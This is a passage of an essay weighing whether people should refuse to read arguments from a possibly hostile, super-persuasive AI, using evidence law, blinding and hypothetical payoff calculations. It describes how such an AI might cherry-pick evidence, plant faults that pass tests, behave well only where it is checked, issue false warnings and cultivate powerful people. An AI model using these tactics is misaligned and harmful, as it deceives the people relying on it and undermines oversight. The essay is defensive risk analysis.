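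In August 2025 the federal judiciary invited comments on a draft Rule 707, which would apply the same test to machine output when no expert testifies about it. The draft covers machines as sources of evidence and doesn't deal with a machine that chooses its evidence to win an argument, but the test would at least require somebody to show how the machine reached its result.

### Bentham and the courts that hear nearly everything

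The English philosopher Bentham made the best-known attack on excluding evidence in *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827). He thought courts should exclude evidence only if the delay and expense of getting it would probably outweigh its value. If evidence was likely to mislead, he thought courts should admit it and warn the people judging it. By this rule, the only reason to refuse to read an AI's argument would be that it probably wasn't worth the time.

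Bentham also attacked rules that barred whole classes of people from testifying. English courts of his time excluded the parties to a civil case, and anyone else who stood to gain from the result, because they had a reason to lie. Parliament abolished the ban on other interested witnesses in 1843, allowed the parties to testify in most civil cases in 1851, and let criminal defendants generally testify in their own defence in 1898. Courts now hear these witnesses and allow for their interest when deciding how far to believe them.

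The law of evidence is an awkward precedent for refusing to listen. Modern rules exclude particular items of evidence but let the witness speak about other things. Refusing to read anything from a speaker because of its suspected motives is closer to the old rule against hearing witnesses with a stake in the case, which English law gave up. A defender of refusal can answer that judges and jurors have met many such witnesses and have some idea how they lie. That experience made it workable to hear these witnesses and allow for their bias instead of silencing them.

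Courts in much of continental Europe operate without rules like 403 and 404. In France and Germany, judges weigh the evidence freely, and lay members of the court in serious criminal cases deliberate alongside professional judges. Pritchard, in *Law*, contrasts the adversarial system, in which each side makes the strongest case it can, with an investigatory one, in which the judge more actively seeks the truth. Free evaluation replaced an older continental system that fixed the weight of evidence beforehand. For the most serious crimes, it required two eyewitnesses or a confession, and because eyewitnesses were often lacking, courts tortured suspects to get confessions. An engineer who decides beforehand exactly what will count as proof should likewise expect a hostile system to produce whatever meets that standard.

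England kept its juries but moved some way towards Bentham. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a prosecutor can use a defendant's bad character if it falls under one of seven headings. One of these covers earlier convictions that show a tendency to commit the kind of crime charged. The judge must still exclude such convictions if they would make the trial too unfair. In *R v Hanson* (2005) the Court of Appeal warned prosecutors not to use bad character to strengthen a weak case. The warning fits the figures in the table, where the earlier conviction misleads the jury when the other evidence is middling but helps it when that evidence is stronger.

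Nobody can properly compare how often different countries convict innocent people, because there is no independent record of who was guilty, and the systems also differ in their police, appeals and written reasons. Continental courts show that a legal system can work while letting its fact-finders hear nearly everything, but those fact-finders usually include trained judges, and German courts have to justify their verdicts in writing.

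### Why exclusion might improve decisions

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known defence of keeping evidence from jurors in a 1991 article, "Epistemic Paternalism". He used the term to mean controlling what people learn so that they will believe more truths and fewer falsehoods. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, quotes Goldman's comparison of the rules of evidence, which protect jurors from their own "folly", with parents who keep dangerous toys away from children. Goldman contrasted this approach with the principle that anyone who controls evidence should pass on everything relevant that is easy to provide. He thought the decision to withhold something should depend on whether it gives people more accurate beliefs.

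Goldman and Pritchard both point out that rules of evidence mainly protect defendants. The comparison with children is therefore less insulting than it sounds. Similarly, an engineer who refuses to read the document protects the people whose electricity depends on her. Unlike jurors, she can also consent to the rule.

Pritchard has a reservation about judging such practices only by the true beliefs they produce. Knowledge may be more useful in practice than a belief that just happens to be true, so those who control information have some reason to promote knowledge as well. If a colleague steers the engineer to the right decision by hiding half the evidence, the engineer may be unable to explain or defend that decision when circumstances change.

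Goldman's defence assumes that jurors make mistakes. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) shows that excluding evidence can help even if they make none. In its model, jurors find evidence tiring to think about and may settle for whatever evidence is easiest to consider.

Suppose a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour, and thinks any speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The juror loses 100 points for a wrong answer. An easy piece of evidence, which takes 5 points of effort, shows whether the speed was below 20. A difficult piece, which takes 35, shows whether it was between 10 and 50.

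| What the juror studies | Chance of a wrong verdict | Total cost to the juror, including effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50 |
| The easy evidence | 30% | 35 |
| The difficult evidence | 10% | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 |

The juror studies only the easy evidence, because the difficult evidence isn't worth the effort. If the judge excludes the easy evidence, the juror studies the difficult evidence instead, and the chance of a wrong verdict falls from 30% to 10%.

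Better evidence can also make things worse in this model. If the easy evidence showed only whether the speed was below 10, it would be so uninformative that the juror would study both pieces and always be right. Lester and colleagues conclude that no simple rule can identify what to exclude, and that judges need discretion. They also prove that exclusion can't help when every piece of evidence makes the others more valuable, as long as studying one doesn't make the others more tiring to study. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold in an adversarial trial, where the two sides offer competing stories, and suggest that this is why only common-law countries, such as Britain and the United States, exclude evidence in this way.

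A company could have the same problem even with an honest AI system. A well-written sixty-page document is easier to read than a thousand lines of test results, and an engineer who has read it may feel she knows enough. If the company withheld the document until she had finished the tests, it would get the benefit of exclusion, and she could still read the document afterward.

*Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) examines a danger closer to the engineer's, in which the speaker chooses whether to reveal evidence and knows more than it shows. In its example, a defendant who may have robbed a shop at 10:00 p.m. has a video of himself at a stadium twenty miles away at 9:20. Such a video is somewhat more likely to exist if he is innocent. But his decision to show it is also evidence, and what that decision shows depends on which defendants show their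 videos.

Suppose, for illustration, that the video exists for 60% of innocent defendants and 40% of guilty ones, and that the jury starts at even odds. If everyone who has a video shows it, seeing one should raise the probability of innocence to 60%. If the jury believes that all the innocent defendants with videos show them but only a quarter of the guilty ones do, it will raise the probability to 86%. But if in fact all the guilty ones show them and only a quarter of the innocent ones do, because they fear that a video will look contrived, the probability should be only 27%. The jurors would have reasoned correctly from a wrong guess about how defendants behave.

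Bull and Watson propose that a court guarding against the worst case should exclude evidence when the speaker's private knowledge could outweigh what the evidence shows by itself. An AI system choosing what goes into a document knows far more about the choice than the engineer does, so much of the sixty pages would be a candidate for exclusion by this standard. They also show that a court should sometimes admit two documents only together. The engineer could likewise accept the system's test results only if she gets all of them.

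### Blinding in trials and laboratories

Doctors and scientists also arrange not to know things. In a double-blind clinical trial, neither the patients nor the people treating them know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. In a Canadian trial of multiple sclerosis treatments, which John Noseworthy and colleagues reported in 1994, two neurologists examined each patient, and only one knew which treatment the patient had received. The neurologists who knew saw a benefit from one treatment, and those who didn't know saw none.

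Forensic examiners are vulnerable in a similar way. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues showed each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged a match some years before, and said it was the mistaken pair from the Mayfield case. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match. The sample is tiny, but only the experts' beliefs about the prints' history had changed.

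Some laboratories now withhold such background. An examiner using *sequential unmasking* studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. This closely resembles writing down one's probabilities before reading the document.

Blinding a forensic examiner differs from most legal exclusion because someone else still uses the withheld information. Suppose a suspect's confession and a fingerprint match each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two are independent, they should move a jury from even odds to a 94% probability of guilt. If the examiner found a match only because she had heard about the confession, the match adds nothing, and the probability should be 80%. Keeping the confession from her protects the value of her evidence, and the jury can still hear both.

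In a clinical trial, an independent committee may see the unblinded results while the trial is running, and can recommend stopping it if the drug is doing harm. The power company could similarly have one person test the software without reading the system's argument, and another read the argument without taking part in the tests. The board would then have a test result that the argument couldn't have influenced, and a reader who could tell them about the faulty relay.

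### Where the parallel breaks

A judge with no stake in the verdict decides whether the jury should hear a piece of evidence, after both sides have argued the question. The engineer's colleague, by contrast, works for the company and may want the software because it would make his job easier. Only the system that wrote the excluded document argues for admitting it, and listening to that argument would defeat the purpose of excluding the document.

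The rules also cover kinds of evidence that courts have seen many times. Researchers can compare how often people with earlier convictions reoffend with how much weight mock jurors give those convictions. The gap between 2 and 6 in the example is invented, but researchers could in principle measure the real one. No such record exists for arguments from a system more persuasive than any human, and the danger may come from a kind of argument that no rule covers.

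A party who thinks a judge wrongly excluded evidence can appeal. Under Rule 103, the party normally has to put on record what the evidence would have shown, so that the higher court can decide whether excluding it mattered. Deleting a file makes that kind of review impossible. The engineer could come closer to what courts do by having somebody store the file unread and setting a date for people who had no part in her decision to review it.

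## Weighing lost insight against manipulation

If the engineer stores the file unread, somebody can still open it later, but until then the company can't use what it contains. We can use the running example to compare this loss with the harm of being misled when the speaker is as likely to be honest as hostile. The example's figures are hypothetical and only illustrate the tradeoff, so they are not measurements of real AI systems.

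### Adding a test

The engineer gets 0 if she refuses to read, if she reads under a rule that bars her from acting on the document, or if she reads as a calibrated listener and declines. She loses only if the document sways her, and her payoff is then 5 × 0.5 − 4 = −1.5.

Now suppose the company has a test that passes all sound software and catches 90% of unsound software. The engineer adopts only software that the speaker recommends and that passes the test. As before, the honest speaker recommends 80% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones, while the hostile speaker recommends everything.

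- The software is sound and recommended with probability 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.27. It always passes, so it adds 0.27 × 10 = 2.7.
- The software is unsound and recommended with probability 0.7 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.42. One time in ten it passes, so it costs 0.042 × 10 = 0.42.

Listening is therefore worth 2.7 − 0.42, or about +2.3. The speaker's honesty hardly affects this figure, which is 2.30 if the speaker is certainly hostile and 2.26 if it is certainly honest.

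The argument hardly affects it either. If the engineer tested the software without reading any of the case for it, and adopted it whenever it passed, she would get 0.3 × 10 − 0.07 × 10, which is also +2.3. She needs only the document's description of the software, which a colleague could copy out for her so that she doesn't read the other fifty-nine pages.

### Who chooses the proposal

That calculation assumes that 30% of proposals are sound whether or not the system is hostile. This would be reasonable if the company had picked the software itself and asked the system for an opinion. But if the system picks the software, a hostile one can choose to offer only unsound software.

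When the speaker is honest, listening has an expected value of 0.24 × 10 − 0.014 × 10 = 2.26. When the speaker is hostile, the software is always unsound and passes the test one time in ten, for an average loss of 1.0. If the speaker is equally likely to be honest or hostile, the expected value of listening is 0.5 × 2.26 − 0.5 × 1.0, or about +0.6.

The speaker's honesty matters again. The engineer breaks even if she is about 31% sure that the speaker is honest, whereas a swayed listener without a test would have to be 91% sure. If the hostile speaker knows how the test works, but the test still catches 90% of honest mistakes, listening is worthwhile only if the test catches at least about 77% of the faults the speaker plants. If it catches none, listening is worth −3.9.

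The engineer can limit the danger by choosing the question, for example by asking the system to compare three products her staff have shortlisted. But she then misses any solution her staff haven't thought of, which may be what she most needed.

Outside a company, people have a harder time controlling which questions they consider. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, thinks some worries about persuasive AI may be overblown. His main concern is that a few powerful actors may come to dominate what he calls the marketplace of arguments, the stock of arguments people use to discuss moral and political questions. Someone who judges each argument perfectly could still spend her time on questions that others picked. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, points out that restricting persuasive AI to governments would also risk concentrating power.

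### When a mistake costs 1,000

Suppose unsound software could leave a whole region without power for weeks, so that adopting it loses 1,000 instead of 10. If the hostile speaker recommends everything, the policy of testing gives 2.7 − 0.042 × 1,000 = −39.3. Testing isn't worthwhile even when the speaker is known to be honest, because its mistakes pass the test often enough to give 2.4 − 0.014 × 1,000 = −11.6.

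| Policy | Loss of 10, hostile speaker recommends everything | Loss of 10, hostile speaker offers only unsound software | Loss of 1,000, hostile speaker recommends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read, but with a bar on acting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read as a calibrated listener, without a test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read as a swayed listener, without a test | −1.5 | −4.5 | −417.3 |
| Adopt what the speaker recommends and the test passes | +2.3 | +0.6 | −39.3 |

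Every policy that can end in adoption now loses. The test would break even in the last column only if it missed fewer than about one unsound program in 155. The company could be 95% confident of that if the test caught every fault in a trial of about 465 faulty programs, but the faults a hostile author planted might not resemble the faults in those programs.

Reducing the loss from a mistake may be easier than improving the test. If the company could try the software at one of its hundred substations, and a fault there caused a loss of 10 and showed up during the trial, the policy would be worth +2.3 again, because cutting the loss to a tenth has the same effect as catching nine faults in ten. In the original example, a swayed listener with no test would get 2.7 − 0.42, or +2.3, if a mistake made her lose 1 instead of 10. A trial doesn't help against a fault that stays hidden until later.

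### What people learn from checking

A test may also teach people how far to trust the speaker. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked psychology students thirty questions about science, logic and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI system told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others.

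In the fifth conversation of one experiment, the AI argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

| What the students learned after each conversation | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 67% gave up their own answer | 21% gave up their own answer |
| Nothing | 38% gave up their own answer | 48% gave up their own answer |

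Students who learned the correct answers trusted a reliable adviser much more than an unreliable one. Students without that feedback did not, and the difference in their trust (38% versus 48%) could be chance.

The more worrying result for the engineer is that an AI with a good record that students could verify talked 67% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% for an AI whose equally good record they couldn't see. Each figure comes from only about 40 to 60 students, but the result is what one would expect if people learn to trust whatever passes their checks. A patient hostile system would behave well wherever the company could test it. The tests would then protect the decisions they covered but make the engineer easier to mislead on the rest.

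Feedback didn't teach the students when to believe the AI either. In an earlier experiment, some students saw the AI give four wrong answers in a row and were shown the correct answer each time. It still persuaded 61% of them in the last conversation, which was about a question they had been unsure of. Across all its track records, the AI persuaded 82% of students when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference that could be chance, so being convinced was no evidence that the AI was right. Students also couldn't tell whether a bad adviser had made errors or had instructions to mislead them, and gave the two explanations almost equal ratings. The engineer would need to know which it was to choose a suitable test.

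### True conclusions that sound strange

In the example, refusing means missing a gain of at most 10. The real loss could be far larger, because the document might contain something true and important that nobody at the company would have thought of.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to improve people's reasoning overall, but warns that it could give anyone the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers and lobbyists for any falsehood. It also warns that people may respond by becoming stubborn and sceptical of all arguments. AI-driven research could uncover truths as disruptive as the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun, and society might fail to take them seriously. Persuasive AI could therefore do harm even if it persuaded no one, by making people stop listening to useful advice.

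Some people who work on the dangers of AI would like its advice on questions such as how likely a powerful system is to turn against its makers, or how countries could monitor a treaty. If they refuse to listen to its arguments, they may lose the help they most need.

Suppose the engineer gives a strange claim a probability of 1%. A strong argument from a speaker with an even chance of honesty has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises that probability only to about 1.5%. If the claim then passes a test that catches 90% of false claims, the probability rises to 13%. Passing a second, independent test that is equally good raises it to 60%. Little of that increase came from the argument, but without it she wouldn't have tested the claim. So an argument can be worth hearing because it gives her something to investigate, even if it justifies almost no change in her beliefs.

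The value of such discoveries is much harder to estimate. If one honest document in a thousand contained something worth 5,000 units, reading would gain 0.5 × 0.001 × 5,000 = 2.5 on average, provided the reader recognised it and acted on it. That is more than the swayed listener's average loss of 1.5. If only one in a hundred thousand did, the gain would be 0.025. Nobody knows which frequency is closer to the truth, and refusing to read the documents prevents people from finding out.

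### Warnings that are genuine

The example also assumes that declining is safe, which it wasn't in the case of the overloading power line.

Suppose the sixty pages also warn that an old transformer is about to fail. A failure would cost 1,000, and replacing the transformer costs 10. If the engineer had put the chance of failure at 0.8% before reading the warning, she would have left the transformer alone, since the expected loss was only 8. If the warning has the same ratio of 1.5, it raises the chance to 1.2%, and replacement becomes the better choice. She trusts the warning no more than she trusts the software, but the high stakes that were a reason to reject the software are a reason to heed the warning, because a new transformer is cheap and does no harm if the warning is false.

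If the company took precautions after every warning, a hostile system could send a new warning every week until the company had spent its whole budget on precautions. It could also steer the company toward a particular precaution, for instance by warning of a storm that only its own software could handle. The engineer should therefore decide for herself what to do about a warning, and have someone inspect the transformer if there is time.

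A commenter under the online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubts that AI advisers will be much more dangerous than human ones, because technical advisers have always exaggerated the threats in their own fields and democracies have survived. The commenter would expect worse outcomes if leaders could no longer follow the issues even with help from rival advisers, and if the simple default actions became catastrophic. "Decline" would then no longer be worth 0, and refusing would offer little protection.

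### When one persuaded person is enough

The example so far has had one listener, but an AI system may speak to millions of people and doesn't need to persuade any particular one of them.

*Slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay on the same forum, argues that an AI seeking power could cultivate many people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. One of them might run an AI company whose systems write code used almost everywhere. The essay reports a friend's objection that people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks and push back. It replies that dictators have overcome such resistance, often by waiting for a crisis. But dictators needed the cooperation of many people, each of whom could have refused. The argument is more convincing for harm that one person can do alone.

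Suppose 10,000 people could each cause a disaster on their own, and an AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance of persuading each of them to do so in a given year. The chance that it persuades at least one is 63%. If nine in ten refuse to listen, the chance falls to about 10%, or somewhat more if the people who still listen are the easiest to persuade.

If causing the disaster required both members of a pair, and they judged independently, the chance would fall to about one in 20,000 even if nobody refused to listen. Splitting up dangerous powers can therefore reduce the risk far more than persuading people to refuse. Like the colleague's veto, this depends on independence. If anything that convinced one member always convinced the other, the chance would be 39%, and one AI system could advise both members of every pair.

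### Refusal would be a change

Comparing every policy with refusal, scored as 0, treats refusal as the status quo, but many people already listen to AI. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, and The Information, a technology news site, reported in July that it was about to reach a billion. People also use other companies' systems. Jones and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that most messages to ChatGPT asked for information or practical guidance, and that 30% concerned paid work.

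If these people refused to listen, they would lose something they find useful. Most of their questions are presumably about things like a recipe or the wording of a letter, where a mistake would do little harm or be easy to undo. The example suggests that even a swayed listener with no test can benefit overall from advice on such choices. The essay on government advisers also predicts that people who distrust AI systems will fall behind those who don't. A company whose engineer deletes such files may lose customers to one whose engineer reads them.

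Refusal wouldn't fully protect them, either. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that once highly persuasive but unreliable AI-written arguments are common, people have less reason to trust any belief they formed through argument. Suppose a colleague who never uses AI, and who judges proposals as well as the honest speaker does, sends the engineer a strong case for the software. If there is an even chance that he took his case from something a hostile AI system wrote, the case is no better as evidence than the file she deleted. She then also loses some of the value of her colleague's judgement, though she never read anything from the system.

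### Who should refuse

Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, recommended that people who judge arguments badly refuse to listen. The figures here depend instead on how much damage a person could do. Someone who is easily convinced but can only waste an afternoon loses little by listening, while an excellent judge of arguments who alone controls a power grid could lose a great deal. So if anyone should refuse, it should be people with power over irreversible acts.

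One objection is that people with little power can do irreversible things together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of belief in witches, which led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe, and suggests that AI could search for ideas that spread as well as that one did. This objection does limit the argument, but having everyone refuse to listen is a doubtful remedy, because those refusing would include the people who would otherwise notice the false idea and argue against it.

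The people with the most power are also under the most pressure to listen to AI. According to the essay on government advisers, the American defence secretary announced in January 2026 that AI models would soon run on every classified and unclassified network in his department. A reader of the essay described how British police banned Israeli football fans from a match, partly because of an earlier visit by their team that an AI system had made up. Nothing suggests that the system was hostile, and a few minutes of checking would have exposed the mistake.

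People in such positions can't easily refuse to listen, since their staff use these systems too, and they have more to gain than most from good advice. For them, a rule against taking irreversible actions alone or because of an untested argument would be easier to enforce than a ban on listening. It would work even if they had already heard the argument without knowing where it came from. A person with sole control of something dangerous has no such protection, and has the strongest reason not to listen.
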